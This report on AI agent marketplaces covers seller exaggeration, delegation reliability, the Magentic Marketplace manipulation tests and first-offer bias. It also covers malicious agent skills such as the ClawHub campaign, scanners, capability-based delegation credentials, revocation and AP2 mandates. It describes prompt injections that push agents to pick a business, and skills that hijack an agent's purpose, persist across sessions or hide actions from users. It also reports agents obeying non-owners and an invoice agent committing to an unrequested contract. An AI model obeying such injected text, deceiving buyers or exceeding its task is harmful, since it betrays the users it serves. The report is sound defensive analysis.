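Sellers running on all five models tested inflated their descriptions. With four of the models, the final descriptions averaged at most 0.8 claims that contradicted the seller's own evidence, and buyers did as well as before. Sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 4.7 such claims on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram. They also copied popular rivals until the descriptions no longer distinguished the tools. Buyers' success rate then fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where choosing at random would have given 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

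Easily made claims can make listings worthless, as Mittal argues, but this happened with only one of the five models. Milder exaggeration still hurt good sellers. In seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform, the most capable tool's share fell by at least ten percentage points. Tang and colleagues did not test whether honest providers would give up, because sellers couldn't leave, cut their costs or change their prices. Buyers also had no ratings, and ratings would normally soften the effect.

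### How errors compound along a chain

A bad choice costs more when the hired agent hires others. If each hop in a delegation chain is correct with probability *r* and the hops fail independently, the final result is correct with probability:

*r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ*

Three agents that are each right 85% of the time produce a correct result 61% of the time, in Mittal's example. Five at 90% manage 59%. Now suppose someone checks the work at each hop and catches a share *v* of the errors. The reliability of that hop rises to:

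*r′ = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − v)*

A check that catches half of the errors raises a 90% hop to 95%, and five such hops to 77%. The table applies the formulas to a chain of five, including the two reliability levels from Mittal's simulation:

| Reliability of each hop | Five hops, no checks | Five hops, each check catches half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5% | 28% |
| 90% | 59% | 77% |
| 92% | 66% | 82% |

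Mittal compares a worst case of 5% with a best case above 80%. Most of the difference comes from hiring better agents, which raises the 5% to 66% even without any checks. Checks alone raise it to 28%.

The second formula counts a caught error as a success, which assumes that somebody redoes the work. The assumption that agents fail independently is also doubtful, because agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Without it, a chain of five unchecked hops that each succeed 90% of the time could have a success rate as low as 50%, if no two hops ever fail together, or as high as 90%, if they always fail together. Shared mistakes can therefore make a chain more reliable than multiplying the success rates suggests. They also make checking less useful, since a checker built on a similar model will miss the errors it shares with the worker.

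### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulates a two-sided market in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for businesses. The simulation runs from search to payment. An assistant searches a catalogue and messages businesses to ask about prices and details. The businesses reply with order proposals, and the assistant pays for the one it chooses.

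The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants and contractors. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the smaller one had a third as many of each. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's utility was:

*U = V × F − P*

*V* is the value of having the request met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price paid. If a meal costs $10 on average, a customer who pays $10 gains $10 if the whole request is met and loses $10 if the outdoor seating is missing. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses across all customers, and it is highest when everyone gets the cheapest offer that meets their whole request.

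The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, plus the open models GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-4b and Qwen3-14b. When the researchers gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum. Assistants did worse when they had to search for themselves. The proprietary models still did better than picking at random among businesses with the right items, or picking the cheapest of these without knowing their other features. The open models' results dropped notably. Qwen3-14b did badly in both settings and sometimes stopped before paying.

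Longer lists of search results led to worse outcomes. When the list grew from 3 results to 100 in the restaurant market, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft reports that welfare with Sonnet 4 fell from 1,800 to 600 units. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its performance. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more, but this didn't improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill the context window and bring in poor early proposals, which the assistants then accept.

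The researchers also had businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some used persuasion, such as invented customer numbers or warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others listed fake credentials, such as a Michelin listing. Others used prompt injections, which were disguised as system instructions to choose the business. A stronger version falsely said that an emergency had closed the business's competitors.

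| Assistant's model | Persuasion | Fake credentials | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version in the restaurant market (1.6 on a scale of 0 to 3 payments) |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | More payments to the manipulator | Often won all payments |
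| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b | Particularly vulnerable to invented popularity | Particularly vulnerable | Often won all payments |
| Qwen3-14b | Too few purchases to judge | Too few purchases to judge | Too few purchases to judge |

### The advantage of answering first

Nearly all the assistants favored the first proposal they received. First proposals won 60% to 100% of the time and third proposals almost never did, which the researchers describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. The bias was weakest with GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where first proposals won 60% of the time and third proposals 13%, a 4.5-fold advantage.

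Position in the search results mattered much less than the order in which offers arrived. When three businesses were identical, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, but Qwen3-4b picked the third result in 57% of restaurant searches and 67% of contractor searches. The capable models could evidently compare options that arrived together but had trouble when offers arrived one by one. These selection rates don't show how often a better offer came too late, so the harm to customers is harder to judge. If the bias toward early offers is general, though, a business gains more from replying faster than from improving what it sells.

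These models are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication on 2026 models. The closest recent studies test related habits. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, had 28 models choose between hotels. Five small models picked the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time whatever it offered, while the other 23, including GPT-5.4, weighed the options to some degree. This fits the earlier finding about position in search results, but the models saw all the hotels at once. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) still found a strong bias towards the first option among AI shopping agents. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), GPT and Gemini agents based their opening offers on the other side's first offer, although the rules didn't require it. Newer models may well wait for better proposals, but these studies don't establish that they do.

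### Testing competence

The most direct remedy is to test agents before hiring them. A could ask B for a battery sales figure that A already knows. If a test costs 50 cents, trying five research agents costs $2.50. That is a lot for an $8 job but reasonable if A plans to hire the winner repeatedly. B could still pass the test with an expensive model and then do the paid work with a cheap one.

Short tests also give limited help in choosing an agent. Wu and colleagues gave candidate agents trial tasks and passed the answers to four ranking programs. For broad goals, the quality of the top five rose by 0.4% to 1.6% with three of the programs and fell by 2.7% with the one based on GPT-5.2. Trial tasks helped most when the candidates' answers differed widely.

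A third party could test an agent once and share the result with many buyers. Mittal wants such testers to publish a signed record that others can check by repeating the test. A public log would help expose invented results, but a tester could still collude with a provider or choose tests that favor that provider's agent. Some work, including open-ended research, is also difficult to test in a repeatable way.

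Many credentials prove an agent's identity rather than its ability. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a directory with three levels of authentication. The basic level checks the agent's certificates, the next looks for unrecorded changes in a public log, and the strictest confirms that the certificate belongs to the agent's web domain. If a research agent passes all three, a client can be confident that it is dealing with the registered agent, but learns nothing about the quality of the agent's research, because none of the checks involves giving it any work.

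Signing a capability claim doesn't make it true. *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2026) proposes signed listings in which agents declare their own performance figures. *InterSAGE* (2026) would require a signed credential behind every advertised capability, but the credential is evidence of competence only if the signer has tested the agent. Zhu and colleagues point out that a blockchain can't determine whether an agent's reasoning is correct, so recording a claim on one doesn't verify it either. A lasting identity is still useful because it lets buyers connect an agent with its past work.

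### Changing how offers arrive

Marketplaces could also list sellers in random order, which stops them from buying the top position or exploiting a model that always picks the first result. This is fairer to sellers, but it doesn't help buyers tell good sellers from bad ones. Tang and colleagues shuffled the list for every question, and buyers on Amazon still did little better than chance once the descriptions had become alike.

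A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together. Bansal and colleagues did not test this, but the better results with simultaneous options suggest that it might work. It would slow down every purchase, and the marketplace would have to limit the number of proposals because some models performed badly with 100 search results.

Training may help agents wait without such a rule. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a selling agent to negotiate with three buyers. All three opened with bids of about $10 for an item listed at $34.99. Before training, the agent quickly settled on one buyer. After training, it kept asking all three for the list price for several turns to see who would raise their bid. A could use similar patience when hiring, but asking for a better price is easier than finding out whose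 research is sound.

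## Malicious add-ons in skill marketplaces

If A hires a bad research agent, it can lose $8 and whatever files it shared. A bad skill can do much more damage. Suppose the user installs a free chart-drawing skill to improve the battery report. The skill's developer can then direct an agent that has access to the whole $20, the user's notes and the user's logged-in accounts.

### What a skill contains

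Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file begins with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents.

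An agent loads a skill in three stages. When it starts, it reads the names and descriptions of all installed skills. When a request seems to match a description, it reads that skill's full instructions. It then opens other files or runs scripts that the instructions mention. The language model receives what a script returns but not its code. In December 2025, the security team Cato CTRL demonstrated the danger with a skill for making GIF images. Its script returned a harmless result to the agent while running ransomware that encrypted the user's files.

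Li and colleagues describe a "consent gap" between what users think they approve and what they hand over. The user agrees to the actions a skill declares, but installation gives the skill access to everything the agent can do, and the skill can use the extra access in every later session. The approval also remains in force if the skill's author changes the files. Skill authors can list the tools a skill needs, but the format doesn't require agents to enforce the list. Claude Code enforces it, while Anthropic's Agent SDK ignores it.

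How much *T* includes depends on the product, since some products run skills in an isolated environment. In OpenClaw, the agent at the centre of the largest incident so far, Unit 42 found no separation between a skill's authority and the agent's, so a malicious skill could act through the user's logged-in accounts.

### How a skill differs from a software package

Malicious packages have long been a problem in public code registries such as npm and PyPI, and attackers have reused some of that code in skills. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill advertised as a calculator that contained functionally the same code as a malicious PyPI package. Both gave a remote attacker control of the machine.

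A malicious package usually runs when someone installs it or loads it into a program, whereas a malicious skill runs while the agent is working on a user's task. Reading passwords can therefore pass for setting up a login, and starting an unknown program can pass for preparation. The skill also doesn't need to contain harmful code. In a sample of 157 malicious skills, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 84% of the harmful elements in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in scripts. The text used false urgency, hidden instructions and orders to keep things from the user.

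Deleting a malicious skill may not undo its effects. Many agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, and a skill that can write to the disk can add lines to that file. The agent can't tell these lines from ones the user wrote.

### The ClawHub campaign

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes requests through chat apps. Its users get skills from a registry called ClawHub. In January 2026, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least one week old could publish there.

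The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January, according to Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* (2026). On 31 January, seven accounts began a mass release of 386 more, 354 of them from a single account. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that its researchers spotted their first one within minutes, and that many skills had the harmful command in plain view in the first paragraph. Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi audited the whole registry with the help of an OpenClaw agent. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), published on 1 February, counted 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to one campaign.

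The attackers chose names that people would search for or mistype. Koi's list includes 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills with names close to that of ClawHub's own software. One account published 28 versions of an "auto-updater" that differed only in a few random characters at the end of the name. Rankings also misled users. The most active account had almost 7,000 downloads, and its skills were among the most downloaded on ClawHub. Li and colleagues cite two security firms that saw automated accounts inflating downloads and reviews, and one malicious skill reached the top of its category.

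Most of the skills had documentation, often 500 to 700 lines long, that described a useful tool in convincing detail but told the user to first install a helper program, which was malware. On Macs it was usually Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, chat logs, the keys that programmers use to log in to servers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. A few skills worked differently. One did report the weather, but it also sent its author the file in which OpenClaw keeps the user's keys for paid AI services.

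Nobody knows how many people lost data. Antiy CERT counted 14,285 downloads for 60 of the skills, but some of those downloads may have been fake, and some real users must have stopped before installing the helper.

OpenSourceMalware contacted the registry's administrators and OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, several times before getting a reply, and most of the malicious skills were still online at that point. On 3 February, the project announced that it had removed them by hand. Steinberger also added a reporting button, and ClawHub now hides any skill that three users report. This helps against malware, but three accounts could presumably also hide a competitor's legitimate skill.

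ClawHub later began to screen new skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, and with a code analyser called ClawScan. It blocks downloads of skills they flag. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that had got past these checks between February and May. *MalSkills* (2026) found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries, including ClawHub, that all claim to screen their listings.

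### Why the counts differ

| Source | Date of data | Malicious | Examined | What counts as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February 2026 | 341 | 2,857 on ClawHub | Skills that an audit of the full registry judged malicious |
| Koi, update | 16 February 2026 | 824 | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | The same, as a running total |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February 2026 | 1,184 | All past uploads to ClawHub (total not given) | Packages from 12 accounts, including those already removed |
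| Snyk's ToxicSkills study | 3 February 2026 | 76 | 3,984 ever hosted on ClawHub | Flagged skills that a person then confirmed |
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | 157 | 98,380 in two other registries | Skills that misbehaved in a test and that two reviewers judged malicious |

The resulting shares range from 0.16% in Liu and colleagues' study to 12% in Koi's first audit. Two other studies of OpenClaw skills also differ widely. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* (2026) reports malicious behaviour in about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first week of February, while *ClawdPwned* found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, or about 2%.

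Timing explains part of the gap. Koi audited ClawHub at the height of the campaign, whereas Liu and colleagues collected skills in January from registries that index public code. The percentage of malicious skills also depends on the registry's total size. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repeats Cisco's claim that over 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub. Koi's figures give 7.7%, because the registry almost quadrupled in two weeks.

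Different definitions explain much of the remaining difference between reported counts. A flaw is a weakness an attacker could exploit, such as an instruction telling the agent to print a password on the screen, and the skill's author may be honest but careless. A suspicious skill matches a pattern common in attacks, such as downloading a program from an unknown site. A skill is confirmed malicious only when someone has established that it does harm and that its author intended the harm.

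The ToxicSkills study (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Report*) found at least one security issue in 1,467 skills and a critical one in 534, and confirmed that 76 were malicious. The researchers' employer, Snyk (2026), announced the results under a headline about "1467 Malicious Payloads", about 19 times the confirmed number. The actual total is higher than 76, though, because the researchers ran out of time to review everything their software had flagged.

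Liu and colleagues went furthest in checking whether suspicious skills were actually malicious. They used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills, then ran each for up to a minute in an isolated environment baited with fake passwords and keys. Of these, 762 did something alarming, and two reviewers confirmed that 157 were malicious. Most of the others were legitimate tools whose normal behavior resembles an attack, such as password managers and security testing programs.

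The 157 confirmed malicious skills are a lower bound. The researchers rechecked a tenth of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 more in total. Another 93% of the rechecked skills contained triggers that never fired during the one-minute test, so the researchers couldn't tell what those skills would do.

### What 703 malicious skills did

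Guo and colleagues gathered 703 real malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts. They recovered many from the edit history after ClawHub had removed them. In 86% of the 703, a harmless-looking task required a fake helper program, as in the campaign described above. About a third targeted cryptocurrency. Only 12 attacked the agent instead of the computer.

These 12 have no equivalent among malicious packages. One made the attacker's code run at the start of every later session, even if the user never used the skill again. Another rewrote the agent's statement of its purpose so that the agent would serve the attacker and spread the new purpose to other agents. A third forbade the agent to explain what it was doing.

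Two accounts published 81% of the 703 skills. Part of this concentration comes from how Guo and colleagues built their sample, since they started from publicly reported skills and then collected everything else by the same authors. But other datasets are also concentrated. In Antiy CERT's count, the two largest accounts published 90% of the 1,184 packages, and Liu and colleagues attribute 54% of their 157 skills to one actor who imitated well-known brands. The number of malicious skills is therefore a poor measure of the number of attackers, since someone who uploads the same skill 28 times adds 28 to the total.

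In the ToxicSkills study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 91% of the confirmed malicious skills used prompt injection, while Guo and colleagues found almost none that did. The difference probably comes from how they classify the fake helper program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose as prompt injection, including a demand to install malware. Guo and colleagues classify most such skills by the malware they deliver. Labels vary in other studies too. *MalSkills* reports data theft in 90% of its 400 malicious skills, while *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) classifies 41% of its 82 disguised skills as malicious installers.

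### What scanners catch

Real attacks are too alike to test a scanner thoroughly, so Guo and colleagues had a language model write 3,214 more malicious skills using a wide range of methods, and checked that each one worked. The real skills and a few test samples brought the total to 3,944. For comparison, they used 4,000 harmless skills, the most downloaded on ClawHub.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
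|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full mode) | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (with language model) | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The first three use a language model to judge what a skill is for. The other two mostly look for known files and patterns, so they raise few false alarms but miss most of the attacks.

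False alarms matter more than is apparent from the table because most skills are harmless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 new skills are malicious, about the share in the ToxicSkills study. Sentry's scanner would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 230 harmless ones, so only one warning in 13 would be right. A registry could pay people to check the roughly 250 flagged skills, but users will probably start to ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

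VirusTotal looks much better on the 703 real skills, catching 88% of them. Most delivered ordinary malware that antivirus programs recognise, and antivirus companies had months to study the campaign before the test. VirusTotal caught only 9% of the real skills that stole passwords or keys directly. Its false-alarm rate is low partly because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

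Attacks written entirely in plain language are harder to detect. AI-Infra-Guard detected 99% of malicious code, 75% of malicious instructions, and 36% of skills that made the agent slip biased or false content into its answers. Sentry's scanner still caught 98% of the malicious instructions, but it also raised many false alarms.

Vendors' own tests can overstate how well their software detects malicious skills. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that Snyk's most serious alerts flagged 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and none of 100 popular ones. But they had found those malicious skills by checking what the same software flagged, so the test left out any that the software had missed.

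Whether an action is suspicious depends on the skill's purpose. Network access, for example, is normal for a skill that publishes websites but odd for one that formats documents. Ou and colleagues therefore have a small language model work out what a skill should need, and then compare this with what its files do. Their system achieved an F1 score of 0.905 on the skills from *MalSkillBench*, compared with 0.886 for Sentry's scanner. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and both missed attacks and false alarms lower it. On the real skills collected by Liu and colleagues, the system's score dropped to 0.807.

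A scanner cannot detect an attack that is added after the scan. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security published a skill with harmless files that directed the agent to a web page the researchers controlled. They changed the page after the skill had passed review and attracted users. Li and colleagues report that the change gave the researchers control of more than 26,000 agents, and that every scanner they tried had cleared the skill. Air Security also found that 12% of 142,836 published skills rely on outside instructions that somebody could change in the same way.

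### Review, signing, pinning and sandboxing

Review before listing would have stopped most of the ClawHub campaign, since the harmful commands were in plain view. OpenAI required such review for ChatGPT plugins, an earlier kind of add-on, but the major skill marketplaces don't. Reviewers would have to keep up with daily submissions, which rose from under 50 to over 500 within weeks on the major platforms. They would also have to assume that the agent will later follow the same text they read, which was false for Air Security's skill.

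Mistakes in review are hard to undo because a skill is a set of files on the user's machine. In July 2026, a malicious skill on another registry, skills.sh, reached 1.7 million installations, though its makers had inflated its ranking and some of the installations may not be real. The platforms removed it within 12 hours of hearing about it, but copies stayed on users' machines and on sites that had mirrored the listing, and the skill format has no way to recall them.

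Signing ties a skill to a publisher whose identity the registry has verified. A near-copy of a popular name would then carry a different publisher's signature, and a banned publisher couldn't return with a new account. The user still has to assume that the publisher is honest and that nobody has stolen its signing key.

Version pinning keeps an agent on the exact version of a skill that the user approved. The agent stores a fingerprint of the skill's files and asks for approval again if the fingerprint changes. This stops an author from publishing a harmless skill and adding malware after people install it. The user must also approve every update, so Li and colleagues suggest asking only about substantial changes. Pinning assumes that the approved version was safe and that it contains all the instructions the agent will follow. The fingerprint of Air Security's skill would have stayed the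 same throughout the attack. Any software that a skill downloads needs pinning too, because an attacker can replace that instead.

Sandboxing applies privilege attenuation to add-ons by running a skill in an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. It works well for the chart skill, which needs only the sales figures. In this case, the user doesn't have to trust the skill's author much, but does have to trust whoever set the limits. Sandboxing is harder for skills that need broad access to be useful. Liu and colleagues found an email skill that secretly copied every message to an attacker. A sandbox that lets the skill send email would also let it send those copies.

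## Identity and permission along a delegation chain

The email skill misused a permission it legitimately held. Programs did this long before AI agents existed. The best-known account, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s.

### The confused deputy

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging notes. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory because it kept its own usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

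The compiler was a deputy for both Tymshare and the customer, and it used Tymshare's authority to carry out the customer's instruction. Nobody stole a password, and every check worked as designed. The operating system couldn't detect the mix-up because the customer supplied only a file name and the permission came from Tymshare.

A research agent can make the same mistake. Suppose B stores notes for thousands of customers and opens them all with one company login. If a stranger asks B to summarise the battery notes by file name, B's login will open them. Okta, which sells identity software, warns that when agent software fetches credentials by user ID, a bug or a prompt injection can supply somebody else's ID. Okta also describes a flaw in ServiceNow's Now Assist, which the security company AppOmni disclosed in October 2025. Agents with few privileges could enlist more powerful ones to extract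 data.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler had what security engineers call ambient authority. It only had to name a file and an operation, and the system applied whatever permissions the compiler had. Most computers still work this way. A program that someone starts on a laptop usually runs with all of that person's permissions, whatever its purpose.

The classical answer is a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies one object and grants the right to use it in certain ways. The term here doesn't refer to an agent's skills. Under such a system, Tymshare's customer would have opened the debugging file first and handed the compiler the open file instead of a name. The customer couldn't open the billing records, so couldn't have handed them to the compiler. In the battery example, A would send B a link that opens only the battery notes. B wouldn't need a general login,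 and a stranger couldn't open the file just by knowing its name.

If possession alone is enough to use a token, anyone who gets a language model to repeat the token can use it too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, therefore recommends keeping credentials out of the model's context window and storing them in a separate credential manager.

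### Four questions behind one login

Most online services control access with OAuth, the standard used when an app requests permission to see your calendar. If you agree, the app receives an access token. In *Agent Identity Framework*, Sharif (2026) argues that this token identifies the app, although an agent running inside the app makes the decisions. If A's company runs 500 copies of A, the service's log shows the same app for every copy, and revoking access affects the whole app rather than only the copy that misbehaved.

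A service that receives a request needs to identify which agent is acting, for whom, on which task and within what limits, but a single login token does not separate these details.

Agents can be mistaken about whom they act for. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira reports on a two-week exercise in which twenty AI researchers tested live agents that had email accounts and access to files. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and the researchers also found ways to fake an identity. The exercise was exploratory and rests on eleven case studies, so it is evidence that such failures happen but doesn't establish how often.

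An example in OpenAI's guide shows why the task matters. A company's invoice agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so it can keep processing invoices. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit. But renewing the subscription means entering into a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A payment system that checks only the supplier and the amount will let the renewal through.

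Many of the services that agents use don't check who is calling. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers in April 2026 and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, no signed messages and no protection against replayed messages. Sharif's company works on AI security, so it has an interest in the problem. The survey also counted servers rather than traffic, and a server that provides public weather data may not need to identify its callers.

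### A delegation credential, field by field

Several proposals would replace the single login with a signed credential for each delegation. The table shows what B's credential might contain. It combines the identity card from *InterSAGE* with the task token that OpenAI recommends.

| Field | B's credential | What it tells the service |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and public key | This running copy of B, and the key that checks its signatures | Which agent is acting |
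| Developer, code and operator | Who wrote B, a fingerprint of its code, and who runs it | What kind of agent it is |
| Principal and path | The person, then A, then B | For whom B is acting |
| Task | Report on the home battery market, with a job number | On which task |
| Permissions | Read the battery notes; buy data for up to $8 | With what limits |
| Expiry and depth | One hour; B may delegate once more | With what limits |
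| Signature | Made with the issuer's private key | Whether anyone has altered the other fields |

When B presents this credential to the service that stores the notes, the service checks the issuer's signature and sends B a random number to sign. Under *InterSAGE*, the number expires after 60 seconds. Only the holder of B's private key can produce a valid signature, so a thief who has copied the credential can't use it. A separate component holds the key and signs on request, so B's language model never sees it. A prompt injection might get B to sign a request it shouldn't but can't steal the key.

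Different parties vouch for the developer, the code and the operator, so an attacker who takes over the operator's account can't pass off other code as B's. This depends on an honest central registry, which signs the cards. *InterSAGE* acknowledges that the theft of the registry's key would be catastrophic.

The task is the hardest field to enforce. Software can easily compare $9 with a limit of $8, but deciding whether a history of lithium mining belongs in a report on home batteries takes judgement. The identity card in *InterSAGE* consists of an identity, a key and a set of permissions, so the task has to come from elsewhere. OpenAI suggests creating a token when the user makes the request, tied to that user and running agent. The agent then exchanges it for short-lived credentials, each for one resource and one action. This lets the company decide about the task before the agent reaches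 anything valuable.

### Shrinking authority from A to B to C

Privilege attenuation can be written as a simple rule:

*authority passed on = what the delegator holds ∩ what the subtask needs*

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of the two. A might have access to all of the person's notes, but the report needs only the ones about batteries, so B gets those. If the report also needed the person's tax return and A had no access to it, B wouldn't get it either. Suppose the person gives A until the evening:

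| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Spend up to $20 | Spend up to $8 | Collect $1 |
| **Data** | All of the person's notes | Battery notes, read only | The text of one query |
| **Actions** | Search, hire and pay | Search and buy data | Answer the query |
| **Expiry** | This evening | One hour | Five minutes |
| **Further delegation** | Two more steps | One more step | None |

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) formalize the rule mathematically in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*. Combining two policies keeps only the tools and data that both allow, the smaller budget and the stricter security level. It also keeps every requirement for human approval or logging from either policy. They prove that the combined policy is never looser than either original and no stricter than needed to satisfy both.

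Taking the smaller budget is not quite enough. Suppose A hires three research agents at once, each with a cap of $8. Each cap is below A's $20, so each agent passes the test, but together they could spend $24. Tripathi and colleagues therefore add a second condition:

*what A keeps + everything A hands out ≤ what A has left*

The software has to reserve each agent's share before it grants the next one. The third agent then gets at most $4.

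These rules were designed for agents inside one company, where it makes sense to limit a helper to the tools it shares with the agent that called it. A planning agent with no right to send email, for example, shouldn't be able to get a helper to send one. In a marketplace, the same rule would defeat the purpose of hiring. Agent A hires agent B partly for subscriptions and databases that A lacks, and the rule would stop B from using them. A marketplace version would have to apply only to the user's property, such as money, notes and accounts, and leave B free to use its own.

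*InterSAGE* also applies different rules within and between companies. An agent can issue a narrower identity card to a helper, but the helper inherits the agent's organisation, and the design doesn't allow delegation to another one. A therefore couldn't issue a card to B. The two would prove their identities to each other and open a session, limited to the permissions that both hold and that the responding agent's own policy accepts. B would then open a separate session with C. A has no part in that session and has to rely on B to keep its permissions narrow.

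The holder of an ordinary OAuth token has to go back to the issuing server to narrow it. With newer formats called macaroons and biscuits, the holder can add restrictions offline, and nobody further along the chain can remove them. B could restrict its token to a single sales table for five minutes, then pass the restricted token to C. Okta reports that no major identity provider supports either format natively, though a provider can get some of the same effect by exchanging OAuth tokens for narrower ones.

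### Revocation, offline agents and cached tokens

Suppose the person cancels the report after twenty minutes, when B and C already hold credentials. In a design with cascading revocation, a service that checks C's credential also checks B's and A's above it. Revoking A's credential therefore disables B's and C's too, and nobody has to track down each agent. *InterSAGE* provides this for identity cards within one organisation. Between organisations, how quickly access ends would depend largely on how soon the session tokens expire.

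Cascading revocation works only if the service checks for revocations. The service may instead reuse the cached result of an earlier check to save time. If it loses its connection to the registry, it must either turn everyone away or rely on old information. Sharif wants agents to carry signed "passports" that anyone with the issuer's public key can verify offline. That lets work continue during an outage, but an offline check can't detect a revocation made a minute ago.

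C being offline is less of a problem in itself. C won't receive the cancellation, but it can't do much until it reconnects, and a service that checks properly will then refuse it. The danger is a service that keeps accepting C's revoked token until its next check or until the token expires, whichever comes first. If the service checks every ten minutes and the token has forty minutes left, C can keep using it for up to ten minutes, or for the full forty if the service has lost its connection and relies on old results.

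Short token lifetimes limit how long a revoked credential stays usable, but an agent with five-minute tokens needs twelve for an hour's work and stops if the issuer goes down. *InterSAGE* suggests sending revocation notices directly to everyone who has cached a card, but leaves to later work whether this would scale to millions of agents.

OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. If A's operator stops the job, a token that B has already passed to another service may remain valid. If the operator revokes the token, B may keep writing with the data it already has. OpenAI advises companies to be able to do both, and then to verify that work further down the chain has stopped. Neither operation can recover the dollar that C has collected or undo the disclosure of a note that B sent to C by mistake.

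### Mandates for purchases

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signed delegation to shopping. More than 60 firms supported its launch, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The original design had three mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. *Agents of Commerce* explains that the intent mandate set rules such as a price limit, a deadline and the features of the item. The cart mandate approved the final basket, and the payment mandate covered the payment.

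AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* reduces these to two linked mandates, a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for how it pays. Each has an open and a closed form. According to the vendor Eco, the user signs the open mandates in advance, and these contain the agent's public key, the user's limits and ideally an expiry date no later than the task requires. When the agent finds something to buy, it fills in the details and signs the closed mandates with its own key. The parties on the selling side then check the closed mandates against every limit in the open ones.

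The seller signs as well. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, requires the checkout mandate to include the seller's signed terms. If the seller later claims a different price, the buyer has both signatures. The mandates are meant to serve as evidence in disputes, though AP2 doesn't move money itself.

In the battery example, the person could sign an open mandate for battery sales data at no more than $5 per purchase. The mandate would contain A's key, so A would have to sign each purchase B makes and could check it first. But the $4 payment to D, the supplier that secretly belongs to C's owner, meets every limit in the mandate. If A accepts the same false statement as B, it will sign.

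### Proposals, advice and standards

None of these designs is an established standard for delegation between strangers, and they differ in how much anyone has tested them.

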